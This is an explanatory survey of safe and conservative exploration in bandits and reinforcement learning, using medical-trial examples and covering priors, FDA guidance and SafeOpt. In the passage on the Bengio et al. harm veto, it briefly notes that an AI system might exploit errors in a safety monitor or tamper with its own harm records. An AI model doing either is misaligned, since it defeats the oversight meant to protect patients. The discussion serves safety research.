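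In practice, much of the extra regret caused by the constraint comes from pessimistic estimates. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could check the constraint against the true averages, and its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB. Similarly, giving everyone B would never break the hospital's constraint, but the hospital can't yet prove it. The paper's improved rule estimates past performance from the rewards actually received, minus a margin for luck. When the most promising treatment fails the constraint check, the rule looks for the most promising one that passes before falling back on the baseline. The paper also shows that checking the constraint only at set dates lowers regret, though results may then fall below the limit between checks.

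A percentage limit also allows a larger total loss as the number of patients grows. A limit of 5% of the baseline's successes allows 30 fewer successes over 1,000 patients and 3,000 fewer over 100,000. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead caps the expected total loss against the baseline at an amount that grows only logarithmically.

### Protecting the total or protecting each patient

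The constraint on the running total protects the hospital's overall results, but not patient 20. B may give that patient no chance of recovery even though the budget stays at zero or above. The previous 19 patients built up the budget, but patient 20 bears all the risk of using it.

A constraint on every round would require each patient's own expected reward to be at least 0.57. This protects the individual, but if A and B are separate drugs, it also stops all learning, because B's lower bound starts at zero and could rise only if patients received B, which the constraint forbids.

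One solution is to choose between policies at random. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies treatments that take several steps. Each episode is one patient's whole course of treatment and has to meet the limit. At the start of each episode, the EpsMix algorithm chooses at random between the baseline and a more exploratory policy. At the hospital, a 5% chance of getting B gives every patient an expected reward of at least 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.57. This meets the limit before the choice is made, but one patient in 20 still gets B, as under the running total. Random selection shares the risk fairly but doesn't make B safer for the patients who get it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the selected policy may fall below the limit.

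The other algorithm, StepMix, gives the patient standard care for the first steps, then switches to the exploratory policy as early as a pessimistic estimate allows. It randomizes between the two at no more than one step. Its regret has the same leading term as unconstrained learning, plus a term that doesn't grow with the number of patients. This extra term grows roughly like 1/κ², where κ is the shortfall allowed per patient, so halving κ can quadruple it. In small simulations with five states and three steps, neither algorithm broke the limit.

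### When a trial changes what comes next

In a bandit problem, following the baseline always rebuilds the budget. In an MDP it may not, because a trial can leave the agent in a state from which even the baseline does badly. A tutor who skips fractions to try early algebra may leave a student so confused that the usual lessons no longer work. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main reason the problem is harder in MDPs. The tutor also has to estimate how the student would have done with the usual lessons from the start, which means reasoning about states the student never went through.

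Even stating the constraint is difficult. Garcelon and colleagues define it using the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies the agent used. Comparing actual rewards won't work, since even the best possible policy can earn low rewards by chance. Comparing long-run averages doesn't account for how well the agent does while it is learning. Averaging over every way the learning might have gone requires information that a single run can't supply.

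Their algorithm meets this constraint with high probability, but in one continuous run of T steps it may have to follow the baseline for a number of steps proportional to √T. The proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, so it does not cover mistakes that no later action can undo. In the bandit case, the number of baseline steps barely grows, and if the agent starts afresh with each patient, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. They tested the continuous version on a simulated stock-control problem, where the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The conservative algorithm never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained one often did early on, especially when α was small.

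### A limit on every patient's loss

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, limit the loss within each patient's treatment. Let V(s) be the total reward a patient in state s can expect from the baseline from now on, and Q(s, a) the total if the doctors take action a once and then return to the baseline. The patient's reward deficit is the sum of the losses so far, and it must never exceed a budget η:

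Σ max{V(s) − Q(s, a), 0} ≤ η

The max means that later gains over the baseline can't make up for an earlier loss. Xu and colleagues also relearn the baseline from all the data after each patient, so once the evidence shows that a treatment works well, later patients must get it or something only slightly worse. Wu and colleagues still compare patient 900 with the original standard care.

The simplest algorithm would explore at the start of each patient's treatment until the deficit might pass η/2, then switch to the baseline. But it would hardly ever explore states late in an illness. Xu and colleagues therefore record the state at which exploration stopped. The next patient gets the baseline until reaching that state, and exploration resumes from there. Pieces from several patients form one complete exploratory course of treatment.

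This provably keeps every patient within budget, with high probability, while average regret per patient still shrinks towards zero. The proof needs two strong assumptions. First, no single action costs more than η/2, which excludes any drug that could do serious harm in one dose. Second, every policy reaches every state from any other within half an episode on average.

The paper's main test, a simulation of treatment for sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection), can't satisfy the second assumption. It has 750 states and 20 steps per patient. With that many states, visits to at least one of them must be 750 or more steps apart on average, while the assumption allows about ten. The evidence for the method in sepsis therefore comes from the simulation results.

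The simulated patients followed a model that earlier researchers had built from intensive-care records. At each step the algorithm chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. It started with 500 past episodes and then treated 50,000 new patients. Xu and colleagues tested budgets η between 0.078 and 0.119, with at least four runs for each. The algorithm's regret levelled off at a similar rate to the regret of unconstrained learning, and the two got closer as the budget grew. They report that the algorithm met the constraint "most of the time", while both the unconstrained algorithm and a conservative one with a limit on the running total broke it significantly more often. This supports the argument that a limit on the total doesn't protect individuals. But the result is weaker than the theorem, which guarantees no violations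 with high probability.

In a second simulation, of HIV treatment, caution had little effect on performance. The best return over 1,000 episodes was 3.84 million with the tightest budget and 3.82 million for a standard learner with no constraint, a difference well within the error.

### Sharing evidence between tasks

Each hospital that learns alone has to go through its own cautious early phase. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath (2026) show how much related tasks could reduce regret by pooling what they learn. They consider T tasks with N rounds each, in which d features describe every action but only r combinations of those features matter, and these are the same for all tasks. Each action taken must have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is about √(rNT),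 compared with dT√N if each task learns separately. With 100 tasks, 100 features and two shared combinations, as in their default simulation, the figure for learning separately is about 700 times the figure for pooling.

To explore safely at the start, the algorithm adds a small random change to the baseline action. This makes sense for a dose, which doctors can raise slightly, but not for a choice between two drugs. The safety guarantee also depends on the tasks sharing the same structure, so data from other hospitals could mislead the algorithm at a hospital with unusual patients. The paper also assumes that the features of the chosen actions are random draws from a normal distribution, which it acknowledges is restrictive after the first phase. The tests used synthetic data and film ratings, not data from patients or students.

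### How good is the baseline?

All these methods treat current practice as an acceptable standard, and most of the proofs assume its value is known. The second assumption is easier to relax. Wu and colleagues show that the order of regret stays the same when the agent has to learn the success rate of current practice as it goes. But even long records of current practice may provide little information about how other actions would do, as Kazerouni and colleagues point out.

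*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) identifies another problem with not knowing the baseline's value. Suppose the data put A's success rate somewhere between 50% and 70%. If the hospital tests A against itself by comparing A's lower bound, 0.50, with 95% of its upper bound, 0.665, A wrongly fails because the test counts the same uncertainty twice. Cheng's method estimates the difference between the two actions directly and revalues all past decisions as evidence comes in. In simulations with α at 0.05 and past records of the baseline only, an agent that estimated the two actions separately fell back on the baseline in 94.1% of rounds. Cheng's method reduced this to 12.1% and achieved about 70% of the improvement that an unconstrained learner made. The unconstrained learner broke the constraint in 16.4% of runs, while Cheng's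 method did not break it in any run.

Current practice may not itself be safe. Sepsis is a common test case for these algorithms, yet Xu and colleagues describe current sepsis treatment as suboptimal, and *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) calls choosing the right doses for each patient "still a key clinical challenge". A conservative constraint with α = 0.05 guarantees 95% of what the baseline achieves, so if standard care works for only 20% of patients, a 19% success rate is acceptable. The first trial of a new treatment must still wait for (1 − α)/α = 19 patients on standard care, however poor that care is. The constraint also doesn't limit harms that the reward leaves out, so those need a separate safety constraint.

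Current practice can also get worse. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019) assumes that the baseline's payoff is constant and leaves changing payoffs to future work. Suppose A is an antibiotic, and resistance lowers its success rate from 60% to 50%. An agent that still assumes A's rate is 60% will eventually settle on A, even if B's rate is 55%.

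## How does prior knowledge prevent risky actions, and what if it is wrong?

The conservative hospital had to give standard care to 19 patients before it could try B once, because its method assumed that an untested drug might help nobody. Real hospitals usually know more, because they may have results from similar drugs, or from adults when the new patients are children. A prior puts this knowledge into numbers. It reduces risk by ruling out options that aren't worth trying, and it sets how much evidence the doctors need before they may take or continue a risky action.

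### Ruling options out

As before, the doctors know that treatment A works for 60% of patients. A third drug, C, did badly in earlier trials, so they give its success rate a Beta(2, 18) prior, with a mean of 10%. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains how to read such a prior as "pseudo-counts". This prior counts as 20 imaginary patients, two of whom recovered, so its effective sample size is 20.

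Under Thompson sampling, a patient gets C only if the success rate drawn for C is above 60%. With the Beta(2, 18) prior, the probability of that is less than one in a million. With a flat prior, it is 40% for the first patient, and several patients would probably get a poor drug before the rule learned to avoid it.

### How much harm is enough to stop?

Suppose a drug can cause a serious side effect, and doctors may use it only while the posterior probability that it harms more than a third of patients is below 25%. One team starts with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior. Another has encouraging data from a similar drug and starts with Beta(1, 9), which is equivalent to ten patients, one of whom was harmed. The table shows the probability that the harm rate exceeds one third.

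| Evidence so far | Flat prior, Beta(1, 1) | Optimistic prior, Beta(1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 67% | 3% |
| Harm to 0 of 3 people | 20% | 1% |
| Harm to 1 of 3 | 59% | 5% |
| Harm to 2 of 3 | 89% | 18% |
| Harm to 3 of 3 | 99% | 39% |

After two of three people are harmed, the first team stops and the second continues. The first team's posterior is Beta(3, 2), with a mean harm rate of 60%. The second team's is Beta(3, 10), with a mean of 23%, because its prior counts as much as data from ten patients, and only three real patients have been observed.

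Neither prior is right for every drug. If the drug harms half the people who take it, the optimistic team will continue past the first three people 87.5% of the time, while the flat-prior team will continue 12.5% of the time. If it harms only a tenth of them, the flat-prior team will stop 27% of the time and the optimistic team almost never will.

With a flat prior, as in the first row of the table, the rule forbids treating anyone, so the team can never collect the evidence that would lift the ban. The constraint on each patient's expected reward caused the same deadlock. The doctors must either treat a small first group before the rule applies or bring in evidence from elsewhere. Cancer dose-finding trials, which use rules of this kind, do both.

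### The cost of a wrong prior

Suppose the earlier trials of C used too low a dose, and at the right dose it works for 70% of patients. With the Beta(2, 18) prior, the chance that any of the next 1,000 patients gets C is less than one in a thousand. About 100 fewer treatments succeed as a result, and nothing in the hospital's records shows that anything went wrong.

The opposite mistake does much less damage. If the prior for C is Beta(18, 2) and C really works for only 50% of patients, they keep getting C and the results keep lowering its estimate. The estimate reaches A's 60% after about 60 patients, with about six successes lost. Bad luck early in a trial has the same asymmetry. But if the prior is too optimistic about safety, people have to be injured before the estimate is corrected. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, the harm rule still permits the drug after three of six people are harmed,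 and forbids it after four of eight are harmed.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how regret depends on the prior in the simplest case, with two actions and two possible worlds. For the hospital, A works for 60% of patients in both worlds, while B works for 70% in one and 50% in the other. Let T be the number of patients and p the prior probability of the world that is real. They prove that regret is at most of the order of

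√(T/p) when p is small, and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1

For 1,000 patients, the first expression is about 316 when p is 1%, and the second is about 3.2 when p is 99%. The guarantee is therefore a hundred times weaker when the doctors put 99% on the wrong world than when they put 99% on the right one. Both figures leave out constants, so they aren't estimates of lost successes, which can't exceed 100 at this hospital.

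Liu and Li also prove matching lower bounds. For any p and a long enough trial, there are success rates for which regret grows this way. But the constant in the bound for small p is tiny, so with p at 1% the bound guarantees a loss of only about 1.3 successes in 1,000 patients.

To see how the loss builds up, suppose B works for 70% of patients, but the doctors give that possibility a probability of 1%. Thompson sampling then gives B to about one patient in 100, and there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 gets it. One success with B raises that probability to only 1.4%, and results from A provide no information about B.

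The proof relies on the reciprocal of the true world's posterior probability being a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. This reciprocal is also the expected wait, in patients, until someone next gets B. The wait starts at 100 patients, and its average over all possible runs stays at 100. In most runs it shortens as successes with B accumulate, but in a few, early failures make it enormous.

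Bayesian regret can't reveal that a prior is wrong, because it treats the prior as correct. A team that is certain of the wrong answer has a Bayesian regret of zero. Liu and Li suggest that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general. Their worst case assumes that the possible worlds have nothing in common, so it doesn't contradict the good results for flat priors. A flat prior gives very little probability to success rates close to the true one, but similar rates predict similar results, so evidence for one also supports its neighbours. Gaussian-process priors extend this idea to neighbouring doses.

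What if the prior is only slightly wrong? Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling with the right prior and with a wrong one, over many tasks drawn from the right prior. The difference in expected total reward per task is at most

2H² · TV · B

H is the number of decisions in each task. TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions.

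If a phone app has ten chances to send a useful prompt, with TV at 0.01 and B at 1, the wrong prior reduces successes by at most 2 × 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 2. For 1,000 patients, the same formula gives a maximum loss of 20,000 successes, which is uninformative because only 1,000 are possible. With TV at 0.01, the bound is informative only for tasks of fewer than 50 decisions.

H is squared because the wrong prior can change the choice at any of H steps, and each changed choice alters the data used for every later one. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for the worst priors, this bound can be improved only by a constant factor. Rules that draw several success rates for each treatment and use the highest are even more sensitive to a wrong prior. Over very long horizons a small error matters less, and it is usually enough that the prior gives the truth some probability, a condition called a "grain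 of truth". If the prior gives the truth zero probability, no amount of data can help, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability and the result stays zero.

### A veto for plausible harm

A wrong prior is most dangerous when doctors act on an average of their beliefs. Suppose two theories about a drug remain plausible given the data. The first has a posterior probability of 90% and implies that a dose harms a patient 1% of the time. The second has a posterior probability of 10% and implies that the drug reacts badly with another medicine the patient takes, making the chance of harm 50%. The average chance of harm is 5.9%, so a hospital that tolerates a 10% risk would give the dose.

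Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check that would run before every action an AI system takes and block the action if it is too risky under any plausible theory.

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable, given the data.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
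3. Find the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives for the proposed action.
4. Reject the action if that figure exceeds the limit.

In the example, the second theory has 10% of the combined probability, so it stays under consideration for any α up to 0.1, and the hospital doesn't give the dose.

The theorem is that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the figure in step 3 is never below the real chance of harm, for any action at any time. The proof starts from nearly the same fact as Liu and Li's. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. Because α is less than this, the true theory stays in the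 set at step 2, and the highest figure in the set is at least the true theory's own.

This holds even when past actions influence the data, as they do in any adaptive trial. For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, checking only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm is sufficient. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

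The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, and someone has to guess its prior probability to set α. If that probability is one in a thousand and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005. Very improbable theories can then block an action, and some of them will predict harm from safe actions. A rejected action produces no data, so a false alarm may never be corrected. One remedy Bengio and colleagues suggest is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

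Their experiment shows how severe the problem can be. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps. Any reward above a set level "exploded" and ended the game, which counted as a death, so the options with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee again requires α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the veto rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With α near one, it rarely intervened and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the risk over theories, and sometimes did worse, with both more deaths and less reward.

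A limit on the risk of each action also lets the total risk grow as the agent takes more actions. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of death, would kill the agent 93% of the time.

Other problems remain open. Calculating the posterior over realistic theories is very hard, a neural network that approximates it will make errors, and an AI system might learn to exploit those errors. The record of harm can also be wrong. For example, a hospital's records may miss bleeds that happen after patients go home. A theory that predicts bleeds and one that predicts recorded bleeds fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, but once the records miss a bleed, the data favour the second. A small α keeps both theories in the set until the first failure, so a system could avoid tampering with its own records, provided the true theory counts tampering as a harm.

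### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

The most obvious source of a prior is past data on the same actions. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a program that chooses which of several language models should answer each request. It starts from logged results, with an adjustable weight, and gradually reduces their influence, which at the default rate falls to about 5% of its original level after 1,000 requests. This protects against an outdated prior, but it also discards good information.

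A learner that has faced many similar problems can estimate the prior from them. Simchowitz and colleagues explore freely in the first several tasks, fit a prior to the results, and use it in later tasks. In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoid specifying an explicit prior by training a model on complete records of earlier tasks to predict each outcome from the ones before it. At each decision, the model fills in every unobserved outcome, including those of future patients, and the agent takes the action that looks best in the completed data. Generating a new random completion for each decision makes this method equivalent to Thompson sampling.

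If the model is perfect, average regret per decision is at most √(K · h / 2T). Here K is the number of actions, T is the number of decisions, and h is the entropy of the best choice, which measures how uncertain that choice is before the task begins. For two treatments that are equally likely to be better, h is 0.69 and the bound is about 26 lost successes over 1,000 patients. If background information identifies the better treatment with 99% reliability, h is 0.056 and the bound falls to about 7.5. With an imperfect model, the bound also depends on how badly the model predicts outcomes in the earlier kind of task. These bounds are averages over tasks, so they don't limit the losses in the one task in a hundred where the background information points to the wrong treatment. They also assume that new tasks resemble the old ones.

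The model has to generate whole sequences of outcomes, not just predict the next one. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) explains why with coin tosses, and the same reasoning applies to drugs. One drug might work for a random half of patients, while another works for everyone or for no one, with equal probability. The next patient has a predicted 50% chance of success with either drug, but testing one patient would show whether the second drug works and reveal very little about the first. An agent that uses only the next prediction can't tell the two drugs apart. The paper shows that such agents can keep losing reward at a constant rate, and that simple bandit rules with no prior information eventually overtake them.

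### Language models as priors and as explorers

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about drugs, lessons and news, so it could supply a prior where no one has collected data. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. After each choice, the model predicted the rewards that the other options would have given. An upper-confidence-bound rule then counted each prediction as a tenth of a real observation.

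In a news-recommendation task with five articles to choose from, regret over 100 rounds was 32 without the language model. It fell 19%, to 26, with a prompt to estimate how likely the reader was to click on each article, but rose to 35 with a general prompt to predict what reward another choice would have brought. In a second task, the agent had to decide whether to eat mushrooms, with a penalty of 35 for a poisonous one. Regret rose from 265 to 295 with the general prompt, and to 365 when the prompt also included descriptions of the mushrooms. The model's predictions for the same action kept switching between a good meal and poisoning.

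This is weak evidence, since each figure comes from a single run and a difference of six clicks could easily be luck. Still, it is clear how the predictions could do harm. If the rule shows all five articles equally often, it adds four predictions, each with a weight of 0.1, for every real result. Predictions then make up about 29% of the evidence however long it runs, so any systematic error in them never fades. Pershin and colleagues also tried lowering the weight automatically when the model's predictions turned out wrong, but regret in the news task was then 33, slightly worse than with no language model.

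A language model can also make the choices itself. Pershin and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Hazime and Farooq in which language models without special training performed inconsistently on bandit problems, and a benchmark by Nie and colleagues in which the models did better with guidance from a standard exploration algorithm. Cai and colleagues cite further studies from 2024 and 2025 that report similar difficulties, and argue that good exploration needs more than predicting the next outcome, the task language models mostly train on. These studies tested models that are now well behind the best, so they are weak evidence of how current ones explore.

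### What the FDA asks of a prior

Drug regulators have to decide how far to trust a company's prior, when the company gains if its drug looks good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its approach in January 2026 in a nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026). It was still a draft on 5 June, when the industry newsletter Clinical Leader published *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026). The guidance deals mainly with the evidence for a drug's approval, but its safeguards are useful for any learner that starts with a prior.

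A sceptical prior expresses doubt that a very large benefit exists. FDA suggests using one where several related drugs have failed, or in trials that may stop early, because lucky early results can look like a large benefit. Suppose treatment B works for 18 of its first 20 patients and treatment A for 12 of 20. The probability that B is better is about 99% with a flat prior, and about 92% with a sceptical prior that is normal, centred on no difference, and has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A trial that stops at 97.5% would end under the flat prior but continue under the sceptical one. If the same success rates held in 100 patients per treatment, the trial would stop under either prior. FDA notes that sceptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

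An informative prior brings in outside evidence, and FDA wants a strong justification for doing that. It has accepted some of these priors. For example, the main analysis of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection that FDA approved in 2022, combined a late-stage trial with results from an earlier one. Companies most often propose such priors for children and for rare diseases, where large trials are difficult. Ji expects demand for them to grow as drugs target narrower groups of patients.

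A prior can be strong enough to decide the result. FDA points out that if a children's trial used the adult results at full weight, the adult data alone would often meet the standard for success, whatever happened to the children. It therefore recommends discounting the earlier data. The simplest method gives each earlier patient a fixed fraction of a new patient's weight, so at 0.3, ten earlier patients count as three new ones. A mixture prior combines the informative prior with a vague one, and the new data shift the weight between them.

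A mixture of priors works well for the harm rule. Suppose the doctors give 80% weight to the optimistic Beta(1, 9) prior and 20% to the flat one.

- Before anyone takes the drug, the probability that it harms more than a third of patients is 15%, so the trial can begin.
- After harm to one of three people it is 18%, and the trial continues.
- After harm to two of three it is 61%, and the trial stops. The two injuries have cut the weight on the optimistic prior from 80% to 40%.

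With a check after three people, this rule would have a 50% chance of continuing with a drug that harms half its users, compared with 87.5% under the optimistic prior alone. It would have about a 3% chance of stopping a drug that harms a tenth of its users, compared with 27% under the flat prior. Someone still has to choose the 80% weight. FDA calls setting these weights the main difficulty of the method and suggests that a formal survey of experts may sometimes help.

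To guard against companies choosing only favourable evidence, FDA also wants them to set the rules for including studies before searching for them, and to explain why they left any study out. To measure a prior's influence, it recommends comparing the prior's effective sample size with the size of the trial. The Beta(1, 9) prior has an effective sample size of ten patients, so after three people have been treated it supplies 10/13, or 77%, of the information.

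Another possible measure is the increase in the false-positive rate, the chance that a useless drug passes. The FDA advises against it, because the measure assumes that the drug has no effect, while the prior assumes that it has some. Companies and the FDA can also agree not to hold a Bayesian trial to the usual 2.5% limit on false positives. The conclusions then depend strongly on the prior, so the FDA wants simulations of what happens when the prior is wrong, including the case where the drug has no effect.

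Finally, the FDA asks for sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors. In the harm example, the flat and optimistic priors lead to opposite decisions when one or two of three people are harmed, so the decision depends on the prior. Both priors lead to stopping the drug when four of eight people are harmed, and to allowing it when one of seven is harmed.

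## Can an agent respect a safety limit it has to discover?

A rule that stops a drug once it has injured too many people lets some injuries happen first. A stricter aim is to keep harm within a limit from the first patient, even though nobody knows at the start which actions stay within it.

### Three promises of safety

Researchers usually state this problem as a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), in which each action brings a cost, meaning harm, as well as a reward. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over one episode, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The task is to

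maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the safety budget. Suppose a program adjusts a blood-pressure drug in intensive care. The cost is the number of minutes a patient spends with dangerously low pressure, and d is 5. The program doesn't know how patients respond to each dose, so it can't calculate J_c for a policy that nobody has tried.

A method that its designers call safe may promise any of three things.

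- **A safe final policy.** The policy in use after learning meets the limit, but patients treated during learning have no protection. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many algorithms for constrained MDPs offer only this.
- **Few violations in total.** The total excess over the limit grows more slowly than the number of patients. If it is 10√N minutes after N patients, it is 100 minutes after 100 patients and 1,000 minutes after 10,000. Some versions let cautious policies offset dangerous ones, so 50 patients with an expected cost of 0 and 50 with an expected cost of 10 would meet the limit of 5.
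- **Safety in every episode.** Each patient gets a policy whose expected cost is at most 5.

The primal-dual method, a common way to solve constrained MDPs, shows why the guarantees differ. It multiplies harm by a penalty weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the weight whenever harm exceeds the limit. The weight can eventually settle at the right level, but the method often has to exceed the limit to find it.

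Even when an agent meets its safety limit in every episode, the limit applies only to an average. If 95% of patients have no low pressure and 5% have 100 minutes of it, the average is 5 minutes per patient. Protecting each patient at each moment requires a separate limit on every step.

### SafeOpt

The best-known method for avoiding unsafe trials is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015. It applies when an agent repeatedly chooses one setting, such as a dose, and similar settings give similar results. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists automated deep brain stimulation among SafeOpt's uses.

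Suppose doctors are tuning a stimulator for one patient. Its settings run from 0 to 12, and each has a score out of 100 that combines symptom relief and comfort. A setting is unsafe if its true score is below 40. The doctors know that setting 2 is safe and that the score changes by at most 10 points per unit. This maximum rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant, L. The doctors don't know the true scores, which change steadily between the values below.

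| Setting | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 40 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 80 |

SafeOpt models the unknown scores with a Gaussian process, which is a prior over whole curves. It treats the scores at any group of settings as jointly normal, and a function called the kernel gives the correlation between each pair. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

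where ℓ, the length scale, determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. If scores have a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, one noise-free result y at setting x′ changes the estimate at x to k·y and the standard deviation to √(1 − k²). That standard deviation is 0.10 at a tenth of a length scale from the test and 0.80 at a full length scale. A test therefore reveals a lot about close neighbours and very little about distant settings.

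Each round of SafeOpt has five steps.

1. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the score at every setting, as the estimated mean minus and plus β standard deviations. Keep the tightest bounds found so far.
2. Add to the safe set every setting x′ that a setting x already in the set can vouch for, meaning that (lower bound at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) is at least 40.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every other setting's lower bound.
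4. Find the settings that might enlarge the safe set, because a score as high as their upper bound would vouch for a new setting.
5. Of the settings found in steps 3 and 4, test the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose a setting is safe if its score is at least 40, and the score changes by at most 10 points per unit of the setting. If tests at setting 2 give a lower bound of 55, the score there is at least 15 points above the limit, so every setting from 2 up to 3.5 is safe. The true score at 3.5 is 65, and a lower bound of 60 there extends the safe set to 5.5. The true score at 5.5 is 45, so even if repeated tests raise the lower bound there to 44, the safe set extends only to 5.9.

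The set can never grow past 6. Setting 8 is also safe, but showing this from 5.9 would require a lower bound of 61 at 5.9, where the true score is only 41. The doctors will settle on setting 3, with a score of 70, and never find the 80 at setting 12. SafeOpt's theorem guarantees only the best setting that it can reach safely. The patient loses 10 points every day compared with the best safe setting, so regret grows in proportion to time. Separate evidence that setting 10 is safe would solve the problem, because exploration could then start on both sides of the gap.

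The same kind of limit applies when actions change the patient's state. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, describe how a larger safe zone gives better data, which improve the agent's model, which then enlarges the zone. Exploration has gone as far as it can when neither the zone nor the model can improve further. They also prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it provide information about what lies outside, which requires assuming some continuity. Any such method would fail on a drug that is harmless up to one dose and lethal just above it.

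### A bound that users cannot know

SafeOpt's safety depends on β, the number of standard deviations in step 1. If β is too small, a lower bound may be above the true score, and the safe set may include unsafe settings. In the valid formulas, β is the sum of a noise term and a bound B on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm of the true curve.

This norm measures how complex a curve is from the point of view of the kernel. For a curve made by adding up copies of the kernel centred at points x₁, x₂, … with weights a₁, a₂, …, it is

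‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

Sharp changes make the norm large. With the kernel above, any curve that drops from 1 to −1 over one length scale has a norm of at least 2.3, and if the drop takes a tenth of a length scale, the norm is at least 20. The norm depends on the whole curve, including the unsafe part that the doctors must never test.

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the valid formula with a guess, such as a constant β of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. This was partly because the usual valid bounds were so wide that they could prevent exploration altogether. Newer formulas give narrower valid bounds, but they still require B. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that engineers can't at present derive a reliable B from what they know about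 a system. An engineer may know how fast a motor's output can change, but nobody has a way to turn such facts into a bound on the norm.

To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random curves with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy data from each. With β fixed at 2, the true curve went outside the bounds somewhere in an average of 27% of the data sets, and the rate varied widely between curves. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such curve with the right kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant.

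| How they set β | Runs with at least one unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Valid formula with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |

The valid formula was set to allow failures in at most 100 runs (1%). The percentages come from a single artificial curve, so they don't predict how often a real system would fail. But they show that failures can be common even when only β is wrong. Overstating the norm as a precaution may make the bounds so wide that the safe set never grows.

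### Replacing the assumption

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution, LoSBO, doesn't use the Gaussian process for safety at all. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant and a known maximum measurement error, E. After a test at x gives the result y, a setting x′ joins the safe set if

y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ 40

If the stimulator scores 66 at setting 3.5 and the error is never more than 5 points, the true score is at least 61, so every setting up to 5.6 is safe. When both assumptions hold, LoSBO never makes an unsafe test, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test, so a bad model can slow learning but can't make a test unsafe. LoSBO explored well in simulations, but there is no proof that it will, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some cases.

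These assumptions are easier to understand than a norm but can be just as hard to check. If the doctors wrongly believed that the score changes by at most 5 points per unit, a lower bound of 60 at setting 3.5 would lead them to treat every setting up to 7.5 as safe, including some that are not. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the Lipschitz constant and the maximum error are usually unknown too. A maximum error is plausible for a good sensor, but much less so for the difference between one patient's reaction and the average.

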